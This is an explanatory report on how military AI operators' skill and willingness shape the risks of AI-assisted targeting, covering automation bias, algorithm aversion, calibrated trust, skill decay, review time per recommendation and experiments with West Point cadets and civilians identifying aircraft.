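# How the skill and willingness of human operators affect the risks of military AI

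## What operators do with military AI, and the terms used to study them

Military artificial intelligence includes software that finds vehicles in drone video, translates intercepted calls, plans supply routes, recommends targets and steers weapons. In most of these uses, a person decides whether to act on the software's output. An operator is anyone who uses a military AI system or approves action on its output, from a drone pilot or an analyst to a commander. Whether a wrong output does harm depends partly on whether the operator can tell it is wrong and partly on what the operator is willing to do about it.

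Most of the software at issue here consists of decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets or actions that a person may accept or reject. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, distinguishes descriptive uses, which collect and display data, from predictive ones, which estimate what will happen, and prescriptive ones, which advise a course of action. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran on decision trees that engineers wrote by hand. Machine learning replaced many of those rules with patterns that the software extracts from large amounts of data. The newer systems can do far more, but users can no longer read through the rules to see why the system made a particular recommendation.

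### One recommendation, from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a truck loaded with irrigation pipe, parked beside a farm building. The next steps mostly follow the workflow described in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven is a targeting platform used by every US combatant command, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

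A computer-vision model scans drone video, draws a yellow box round a truck and labels it a rocket launcher. An analyst then confirms or deletes the label, or delays the decision by asking for a second pass of the drone or a view from another sensor. The analyst checks only what the model boxed, and nobody looks through the rest for objects it missed, because there is too much imagery. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

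If the label stands, the truck becomes a candidate target. Staff check it against radar, intercepted signals and documents, and look for civilians nearby. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a tool that can help by searching data sources for signs of people or civilian buildings at risk. At this stage staff can reject the target, hold it until they know more, or pass it up the chain with their doubts attached. If they leave the doubts out, the next reader gets a firmer claim than the analyst made. The software may also rank the candidates, and *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that a ranking influences which potential targets the user sees and focuses on.

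The next step is choosing a weapon. The system proposes aircraft or launchers and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. An operator can pick a lower-ranked option, perhaps one with a smaller warhead, or decide that none is suitable. Staff also estimate collateral damage, the harm they expect the attack to cause to civilians or civilian property.

Someone with the authority to approve the strike then decides whether to do so. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and a ranking on a screen does not settle that question. The commander can refuse, send the file back with questions or refer it to a higher headquarters. After the order, a person watching the video may still have time to call off the strike. Analysts assess the damage afterwards, which may be the unit's only chance to find out that the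 label on the truck was wrong.

A unit can shorten this chain considerably. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan), published by the defence publisher Janes, reports that Palantir, the company behind Maven, can automate parts of the process so that a person approves the target and the software connects the remaining steps. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. CSIS argues that such software speeds up targeting without reducing rigour. An account from Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, partly supports this. He recalled analysts spending 97 per cent of their time fetching data and 3 per cent analysing it. But it is up to the commander whether to use the saved hours for closer checking or for more targets. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026)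 reports that critics raised this concern about speed at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the operator's position are in, on and out of the loop. An operator in the loop must approve a strike before it happens, as the commander must with the strike on the truck. An operator on the loop supervises a system that can find targets and fire by itself, and according to Bode may have only a short time to veto an attack. When the operator is out of the loop, the system tracks and attacks targets with nobody involved or watching.

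An autonomous weapon system operates in the second or third of these ways. The US Department of Defense's directive governing such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines one as a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Sari (2026) gives the example of the Phalanx, a ship's gun that entered service in 1980 and runs from search to firing with no operator input during the engagement.

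Supervising a Phalanx differs from judging the truck because most of the human judgement comes early, when people decide which kinds of target the weapon may attack, where and for how long. After activation, the operator watches for trouble and has to act within the time available. Blanchard and Bruun describe the resulting difference in risk as one between direct and indirect harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes the truck for a launcher attacks unless stopped, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake leads to harm to the farmer only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

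A single weapon can fall into more than one of these categories. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires. Wood and colleagues describe Ukrainian drones with "last mile" autonomy, in which a pilot flies the drone until jamming cuts the link and software then completes the attack. The operator can therefore be in the loop at take-off and out of it at impact. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, and the US definitions are based mainly on the operator's role. The US definitions may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

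A person's position in the process is also a poor guide to how well that person can judge. Bode warns that a human at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, goes further and argues that more human control can sometimes make things worse. Her example is that F/A-18 fighter pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle better than even an elite pilot and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The example is a good one, but catapult launches vary much less than the view over a farm does.

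### Drafting intelligence with a language model

A large language model, an AI that produces text in response to written requests, gives the operator a different kind of output to check. Wood and colleagues report that vendors advertise such models for writing briefings and draft reports. They also describe a product from the company Primer that extracts Russian speech from intercepted audio, translates it into English and condenses it into bullet points. This process could make a harmless local expression look like a threat. To catch the error, an analyst would need to know the dialect and have time to check the recording, and an analyst who could do that would have less need for the summary.

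There may also be no clear moment of approval. A wrong sentence can end up in a briefing to a commander who may not know which sentences a machine wrote. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that language models can present false information confidently and invent justifications for it, which makes the error harder to spot than a yellow box round the wrong truck. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) also worry that when one chat window lets operators identify enemy units, search the literature and generate plans, they are likely to use it for tasks that nobody has tested.

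### Capability and willingness

The operator's capability and willingness matter in all of these settings. Capability is the operator's ability, in the conditions of use, to understand the system, check its output, notice failure and intervene in time. It depends on training, the time available and whether the screen shows the original video. Willingness is how prepared the operator is to use the system, act on its advice, override it or refuse it.

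An operator's skill and willingness are different qualities, though they are easily grouped together as something like professionalism. The difference is clear in a single act, such as rejecting the false label on the truck.

| | Willing to reject the label | Unwilling to reject the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to see the error** | Notices the pipes in the video and stops the strike | Notices the pipes, but approves because the commander wants targets quickly |
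| **Unable to see the error** | Would stop a doubtful strike, but sees only the label and a map | Sees only the label and a map, and would approve whatever the screen recommended |

Three of the four operators approve the same strike, and someone who knew only the outcome could not tell them apart, but they need different remedies. Access to the video would help the operator who is willing but unable, and a rule protecting people who refuse would help the one who has already seen the pipes. Neither would benefit from the other's remedy, but the operator who is neither able nor willing needs both.

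Two cautions apply to the grid. First, willingness depends on the task, so an analyst may be happy to let software count vehicles but refuse to let it nominate people for attack. Second, willingness to reject advice is not always good, because an operator who cannot tell good advice from bad, and rejects whatever looks doubtful, will reject correct warnings along with false ones.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and calibrated trust

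Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, follow earlier work in dividing it into two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an analyst confirms the launcher label even though the pipes are in plain view. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an analyst who no longer searched the picture would miss a real launcher under a nearby net if it were outside any yellow box.

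Automation bias means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants, so one mistaken strike does not prove it. Suppose a system labels nine in ten vehicles correctly, and an analyst working alone labels seven in ten correctly. An analyst who always follows the system will be wrong one time in ten instead of three. Proving automation bias requires further evidence, such as signs that the analyst ignored visible evidence or relied on the system just as much after its accuracy fell.

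Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied instead on their own wrong judgement. They add that the two failures are not ends of a single scale. A person cannot both over-trust a system and be averse to it, but can be free of both.

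The goal is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston may do badly on Germany because the landscape looks different. A well-calibrated analyst would rely on it in Houston and check its results by eye in Germany. But the analyst would need to know where the training images came from, and drops in performance are not always visible in the output. Calibrated trust therefore depends partly on capability, since good judgment can't make up for missing information.

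### The risks, and what the evidence can show

The four risks are civilian harm, friendly fire, escalation between states, and missed threats. The truck example illustrates civilian harm. Friendly fire happens the same way, except that the mislabeled target is one's own unit. A commander could cause escalation by acting on a false warning that a rival was preparing to attack, and Kahn names unintended conflict among the dangers of automation bias. Threats are missed when the system fails to flag an attack or the operator dismisses a correct alert. This risk gets less attention, perhaps because, as Kahn and colleagues note from research in psychology, people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action even when the results are equal. There is also a tradeoff between missed threats and the other risks, since an operator who rejects more recommendations will spare some civilians but let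 some real attacks through.

Experiments give the clearest evidence on reliance, because the researcher knows the right answer. Kahn and colleagues had cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, identify a target, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their minds. The researchers could count how often cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one after bad advice, and compare the algorithm's effect with the analyst's. But the whole survey took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. Surveys of military personnel measure stated willingness, which may differ from what the same people do under orders.

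Trials of trained crews using working software can show how people and software perform together, but only in scenarios that the organisers chose. Case reports are the only evidence from actual combat, where the fear and consequences are real. They rarely include how many recommendations operators rejected or how many were correct, so they can show that a failure happened but seldom how often such failures occur. Secrecy makes this worse, as in the conflicting accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that ranks people as suspected fighters. Studies of training and interface design bear most directly on what armed forces could change. In these studies, researchers alter one thing, such as the warning on a screen, and measure whether operators make fewer mistakes. Agreements between states record what governments have promised about operators, but they do not show what happens in command posts.

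## Theory: how skill and willingness change the risk

### When operator and machine disagree

An operator's reliance on software matters only when the two disagree. If both mistake a farm truck for a rocket launcher, it makes no difference how much the operator trusts the software. If they disagree on a yes/no question, such as whether the truck is a target, exactly one of them is right, and the operator has to choose between the software's answer and their own.

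Let p be the probability that the machine is right in a disagreement. Let r be the probability that the operator follows the machine when it is right, and w the probability that the operator follows it when it is wrong. The operator errs either by rejecting right advice, with probability p(1 − r), or by following wrong advice, with probability (1 − p)w. The error rate is the sum of the two:

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w

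Suppose the machine's answer is "target", the operator's is "not a target", and p is 0.8. An operator who rejects right advice misses a target, and one who follows wrong advice makes a wrongful strike. The table compares an operator who always follows the machine, one who never does, and a selective one who follows 70 per cent of right advice and 10 per cent of wrong advice. The last column counts a missed target as 1 and a wrongful strike as 20.

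| Operator | Wrongful strikes per 100 disagreements | Missed targets per 100 disagreements | Error rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows (r = 1, w = 1) | 20 | 0 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| Never follows (r = 0, w = 0) | 0 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Selective (r = 0.7, w = 0.1) | 2 | 24 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

An operator who always follows the machine makes the fewest errors, but all of them are wrongful strikes. If each wrongful strike is given a weight of 20, that policy becomes the worst of the three, and the selective operator does best despite making more errors.

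The ranking depends on the assumed weight of 20. With these probabilities, the selective operator ranks first at any weight between about 1.3 and 28. At lower weights it is better to follow the machine every time, and at higher weights it is better to reject every disputed target. A ship's crew facing incoming missiles might reasonably choose a weight below 1, since a missed threat could kill everyone aboard.

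Capability appears in the formula as the gap between r and w, because a capable operator can tell good advice from bad. Willingness to follow the machine raises or lowers r and w together. If operators cannot tell the difference, r equals w, and in this example the cost rises with willingness, from 0.8 if they always refuse the machine's advice to 4.0 if they always accept it. Always accepting would be better than always refusing only if the machine were right in more than about 95 per cent of disagreements. A course that made such operators more willing to follow the software without making them better at checking it would therefore do harm.

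When the machine's answer is "not a target" and the operator wants to fire, rejecting correct advice becomes the more dangerous mistake, because it leads to a wrongful strike. If p is still 0.8, the expected loss is 0.2 for an operator who always follows the machine and 4.82 for the selective operator. The USS Vincennes was a case of this kind, if the ship's system had identified the airliner correctly. An operator's general attitude to machines is therefore a poor guide to the risk, since the same scepticism can protect civilians when the machine classifies them as targets and get them killed when it doesn't.

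The value of p also depends on how common the target is, so it can differ from the accuracy figure in a vendor's brochure. In the earlier example, the software is right about nine vehicles in ten and the analyst about seven. Suppose their errors are unrelated. If half the vehicles in view are launchers, the software is right in about 79 per cent of the cases where it alone sees one. If only one vehicle in ten is a launcher, there are more chances for a false alarm, and the figure drops to 30 per cent. In that case, even the selective operator does worse than someone who ignores the software. False alarms also affect willingness. In a 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly lead people to neglect a system, often because its designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the real event was.

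### Why a more reliable machine can get worse checking

The formula treats r and w as fixed, but the machine changes them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, is the classic account. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, and then leave people to watch the automation and step in when it fails.

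People are bad at keeping watch. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can replace a human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also monitor a machine less effectively the longer it has worked acceptably.

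When a machine makes decisions faster than a person and on more information, the operator cannot check in real time that it is applying its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, yet the organisation may have bought the machine because human judgment was not good enough for the job. Bainbridge concluded that a person monitoring such a machine has "an impossible task". She recommended that the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. Armed forces that buy targeting software for its speed would lose some of that speed if they took her advice.

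Better software can let fewer errors through even if it makes operators less alert, but more may get through when the software fails. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 1,000 labels and an alert analyst catches 80, so 20 get through. An improved version makes 10 errors, and the analyst, who now rarely sees one, catches only 1. Nine get through, less than half as many as before. But if the unit moves to unfamiliar terrain, where the software again makes 100 errors, and the analyst still catches one in ten, 90 get through. Lecture slides from NASA describe a similar general pattern, in which more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. To reduce those problems, the slides propose transparency, meaning displays that keep the operator aware of the situation.

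Bainbridge's plant operators watched steady dials, as the supervisor of a Phalanx gun does for most of a shift. An analyst with a queue of targets is busy, so boredom is less likely to explain poor checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Many researchers then assumed that automation bias also required competing tasks. Lyell and Coiera's *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017) reviewed 40 studies and found automation bias in single tasks as well, typically when people were making a diagnosis and the machine's answer was hard to verify.

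On that evidence, relieving an operator of other duties should help with a Phalanx but may do little for someone judging whether a man is a fighter from phone records and past contacts. Verifying a claim about a person may take almost as much work as producing it, whereas looking at a truck again takes seconds. Lyell and Coiera attribute the bias to mental load, but few of the studies they reviewed reported whether errors rose significantly above those of a control group. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on software that warns of prescribing mistakes, also fits their explanation badly. Participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect alerts, but neither harder tasks nor interruptions made these failures worse. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

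Medical studies also give some idea of how large w can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. Skill reduced the effect of wrong suggestions, but the effect remained large. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than a system in clinical use would get wrong, and no patient depended on the answers. A separate study of ten breast-screening readers found errors of omission. Their median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71 per cent without its help to 39 per cent with it.

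### What trust adds

Operators cannot work through a complex system's reasoning every time they use it, so they fall back on trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They treat reliance as behavior. In their model, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and circumstances affect whether the person acts on that intention. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust it but follow it because checking would take too long. Willingness therefore covers more than trust, and a questionnaire about trust may be a poor predictor of what operators do.

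Besides calibration, Lee and See consider the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. If accuracy falls from 95 to 60 per cent and an analyst's confidence drops only from "high" to "fairly high", the analyst's trust has poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust depends on the particular function and moment. An analyst whose trust is highly specific might trust the software to find vehicles but not to identify their type, and trust it less in fog.

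To trust in this way, people need information, which Lee and See sort into performance (how well the machine has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. An analyst who knows only a targeting system's results may stop using it after one conspicuous failure, whereas someone who knew why it failed could keep using it where that cause was absent. Military analysts may lack information about performance and process, since they seldom learn whether a strike hit the right target, and machine-learning systems do not expose their rules. A little knowledge may even make matters worse. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite research in which slight familiarity with a technology led to overconfidence in it, a version of the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

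The little evidence that Lee and See report suggests that picking naturally suspicious people as operators could increase the risk rather than reduce it. In a 1993 experiment on automation whose reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency detected 53.4 per cent of the machine's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

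### How skills decay

An operator who rarely does a task by hand gets worse at it. Bainbridge describes a once-experienced plant operator who has to take over after months of monitoring. The operator has lost the fine timing that kept the process steady, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. The job also calls for more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong with the plant. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

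For a targeting analyst, the equivalent skill is recognising a launcher in raw video. Sánchez searched for direct evidence of such a loss in medicine and found only one study, from four Polish endoscopy centres. Before AI came into routine use there, nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of unaided colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of unaided colonoscopies. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the drop. It also does not show whether the loss lasts.

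Even a small loss of skill could matter. If the selective operator in the table followed 15 per cent of wrong advice instead of 10, the average cost would rise from 0.64 to 0.84, slightly more than the cost of rejecting every disputed target. The loss can also lead to further loss. As the analyst's judgment deteriorates, the machine is right in a larger share of their disagreements, so deferring to it becomes more sensible and the analyst gets even less practice.

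To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator time where that was impossible. An analyst, for example, could spend half an hour a day labelling video with the software switched off. But simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she also wanted training to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She thought that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, might require the most spending on training. A defence ministry that bought a system to save labour may be reluctant to spend that money. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea to training, procedures and design, each of which can worsen the problem it was meant to solve.

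### Minutes per recommendation

A skilled and willing operator still needs time. Suppose software sends a headquarters 600 recommendations a day, and six reviewers each have eight hours to deal with them. They can spend an average of 4.8 minutes on each recommendation. If an upgrade triples the output and the staff stays the same, that falls to 1.6 minutes.

Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and involves opening the original video, comparing a second sensor and looking for civilians nearby. The six reviewers can do 288 such checks a day, which covers 48 per cent of the original 600 recommendations and 16 per cent of the 1,800 after the upgrade. Checking all 1,800 would take 38 reviewers. The shortfall would be worse at busy times. If half of the original 600 arrived in a single hour during an offensive, the six reviewers would have 1.2 minutes for each.

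A headquarters could instead sort the cases by difficulty. Spending one minute on each of 1,620 easy recommendations would leave seven minutes for each of the 180 hard ones. But someone has to identify the hard ones. If the software does the sorting, a wrong recommendation that it gave high confidence will get only one minute of review, and the reviewers will face Bainbridge's problem again.

When there are too few reviewers to check every recommendation, a decision-support system can leave some unapproved and miss targets, while a supervised autonomous weapon can carry out unchecked strikes. If a commander presses staff to clear the queue, a decision-support system can come close to operating like a supervised autonomous weapon. The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) examines how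 that duty applies to decision-support systems, using Israel's reported deployment of Lavender in Gaza. Much of the criticism of that deployment has focused on accounts of very short approval times.

The time available limits what an operator's skill can achieve, but extra minutes do not guarantee a better decision. Bainbridge mentions a study in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

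### Restraint when every target is lawful

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) summarises an argument he developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany that military AI could cause harm even without errors. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces and military objects but does not require armed forces to attack every lawful target. They often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot find and process all the targets they might lawfully strike. Software removes much of that last limit. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with a system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year.

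The law judges civilian harm attack by attack. Thousands of strikes can therefore add up to enormous destruction without a single violation, as long as the civilian deaths from each strike are not excessive in relation to its military advantage. Shany and Shereshevsky, in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, note that much of the professional debate on autonomous weapons has been about whether they can comply with the law. Even a weapon that complied perfectly could still contribute to this cumulative destruction.

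The error formula has the same limitation. It counts a rejected lawful target as a miss, so a commander who spares a bridge because a town depends on it is scored as having made a mistake. Calibrated trust does not help here either, because the machine is right that the target is lawful and the operator knows it. The outcome depends on the operator's willingness to leave a valid target alone, and a long list of approved targets may make that choice harder to justify to superiors.

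The argument holds only if target identification was what limited the number of strikes. If a force has bombs and aircraft for only ten strikes a day, a list of 50 targets cannot raise that number. It might reduce civilian harm by letting the commander choose the ten targets with the fewest civilians nearby. If the force can carry out 50 strikes a day but previously had only ten targets, attacks could rise fivefold. Civilian harm would then rise too, unless the average harm per strike fell to a fifth of its previous level or less. Better identification might achieve some of that reduction, but there is no reason to assume it would achieve all of it.

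Shereshevsky also thinks the danger is greatest where hostility has already weakened moral and practical restraint, but in such wars a state might cause vast destruction even without the software. He treats whether it would as an open empirical question and describes his whole argument as theoretical. A good test would compare the numbers of targets, strikes and civilian deaths before and after a force adopted such a system, while accounting for changes in munitions, rules and the intensity of fighting. Armed forces hold most of these figures and rarely publish them. For now, this is a plausible way for harm to grow, and the argument is most convincing for a well-supplied force that was short of targets.

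One response that Shereshevsky and Shany consider is a stricter proportionality rule for strikes assisted by such software. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow civilian harm only in strikes on high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high value" would be hard to define, and that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

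### Do commanders' rules matter more than operators' minds?

A sceptic could accept all these mechanisms and still think that commanders affect the risk more than operators do. Commanders choose the operating mode, staffing and daily quota, and an operator with 90 seconds and an order to clear the queue has little chance to act on their own attitudes. Parasuraman and Riley describe a related problem, in which managers introduce automation without considering its effect on human performance and leave operators with whatever tasks remain.

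The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS, a ship-based air-defence system, offer some support for this view. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two because they have similar automatic functions but work under different rules. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and critics faulted the training for its rote drills. The Navy had several qualified sailors identify each radar contact, and its training material warned that the equipment might be malfunctioning. As a result, Patriot crews relied on the machine more than AEGIS crews did.

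Yet people made fatal errors under both sets of rules. In 2003 Patriot units misclassified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's Patriot incidents, according to Kahn and colleagues, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and the person who had to approve the engagement confirmed it even though the track was wrongly identified. The Vincennes crew worked in a service that favoured human judgment, and their judgment failed under stress. The comparison cannot show which service's approach was safer, because there were so few accidents and there is no count of the engagements that went well, but it does show that people given the final say may still lack the skill to use it.

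Commanders largely control how much time and information operators have and which mode the system runs in. The operator's skill and willingness affect what happens within those limits. But operators sometimes ignore the limits. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

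## Experiments on identifying targets with machine advice

Two linked experiments test a simple version of the operator's problem. A person identifies an aircraft, gets a second opinion from a human or a machine, and may then change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave this task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) then gave it to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians from the first study. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the civilians did. The researchers also put "algorithm aversion" at about 45 per cent in both groups, but the trial counts suggest that much of what they counted as aversion was people agreeing with the machine.

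### The aircraft task

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. A guide showed them which features to compare: the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They started with five practice rounds, with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. They then completed ten experimental rounds, five easier and five harder, in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. Some of the harder pictures hid one feature completely, so participants could not verify the answer by eye.

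After each first answer, participants read a message from a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The message identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy, then said whether the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or was still undergoing testing and training. Participants could then keep or change their answer. Each round was randomly assigned to one of nine conditions. Eight covered every combination of adviser type, level of testing and training, and whether the advice was correct. The ninth was a control in which the team could not be reached and the first answer was final.

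The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, rather than using an algorithm to generate it. It was therefore right about half the time, however well tested the adviser supposedly was, which is no better than guessing between two possible answers. Random assignment lets researchers compare responses to good and bad advice, but it also makes ignoring the adviser a sensible policy. Someone who can identify 77 per cent of the aircraft unaided, as the cadets did in practice, should expect the adviser to be right in only 23 per cent of their disagreements (p = 0.23 in the notation of the theory section). Participants had little chance to discover how unreliable the advice was, because the feedback came in the practice rounds.

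### Results from nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were representative of adults, or of urban adults in Russia and China. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for military personnel, since fairly junior staff would do this job and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. The later study casts doubt on that, because in its practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians of about the same age 52 per cent.

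Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. They switched most often for the human analyst when advisers were described as well tested, but more often for the algorithm when advisers were described as still in testing. These differences were small. In rounds with AI advice, describing the AI as well tested rather than still in testing raised switching by 1.7 percentage points, and a harder picture raised it by 3.5 points.

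Success in the practice rounds made more difference. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. The best performers also paid some attention to the description of the AI, switching in about 20 per cent of rounds when it was well tested and 16 per cent when it was still in testing. This is reasonable if the description is true, since a skilled person has less to gain from advice and should want a better adviser.

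One regression shows a general preference for AI advice of 4.5 percentage points, which may result from how the analysis counted control rounds. The regression covers 90,160 rounds, but participants received advice in only 80,158 of them. The rest were control rounds, in which nobody could switch. If the analysis counted those as decisions not to switch and grouped them with the human-advice rounds, it would produce a gap of about 4.5 points even if people treated the two advisers identically.

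### Does a little knowledge increase reliance?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill or knowledge in a field to overrate themselves. Horowitz and Kahn predicted a version of it for AI, in which people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would rely on it too much, and people who know a lot would rely on it about as much as is warranted.

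To test this, the researchers scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1. The score combined a two-question quiz, familiarity with AI from news and conversation, and experience of programming or using AI products. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, so the researchers gave the quiz a weight of one fifth and the other two parts two fifths each, which means the score reflects exposure to AI more than understanding of it.

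The table gives the model's predictions of how often people would switch after AI advice.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four measures show the predicted hump, and the statistical evidence for a curve is good. The curve is harder to interpret, because a switch can be a mistake or a correction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, makes this point about switching rates in general. A person who rarely switches may be averse to algorithms, or may have noticed that their own answers are better.

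The right-hand side of the curve is also based on few people. According to the coefficients in Horowitz and Kahn's 2023 preprint, the curve peaks at a combined score of about 0.42, but roughly three quarters of participants scored below 0.31. The 16 per cent at the end matches the fitted curve at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest scores recorded, just under 0.9, the curve gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background. Switching rates alone therefore give little reason to call the people at one end averse and those at the other well calibrated.

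Better evidence comes from the answers that people with poor practice scores changed. Among those with little AI background, only about half of the changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This is what one would expect if knowing about AI helped people tell good advice from bad. But the result covers only participants who scored poorly in practice, and people who know about AI may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read instructions.

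The experiment also did not measure whether people overrated their understanding of AI, which is the mechanism that the name "Dunning-Kruger" implies. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measured overconfidence more directly, by asking participants how many tasks they had got right and subtracting the true number. It concluded that an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance on AI. However, it measured confidence in the task, and an operator who overrates their skill at identifying aircraft may dismiss good advice, whereas overrating their understanding of AI may lead them to accept bad advice.

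The shape of the curve may also depend on the task. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it, apparently because what it did seemed magical to them. Most of its seven studies tested knowledge with 17 or 25 questions, compared with two in the aircraft survey. The relationship reversed for tasks that did not seem to need distinctly human qualities, where people who knew more were more willing to use AI. Comparing wing shapes is probably such a task, so it makes sense that reliance at first rose with knowledge. A language model that writes a fluent intelligence summary may seem more human, so the analysts who know least about it could be the keenest to use it. This is only a guess about analysts, because the paper studied consumers and measured their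 willingness to use AI rather than their acceptance of wrong answers.

### Cadets and civilians

For the second experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin surveyed the cadets in 2025. They compared the cadets with all respondents to the 2022 survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The average age was about 22 in both groups. The cadets had more AI background, averaging a score of 0.41 against 0.25, and 14 per cent of them answered both quiz questions correctly.

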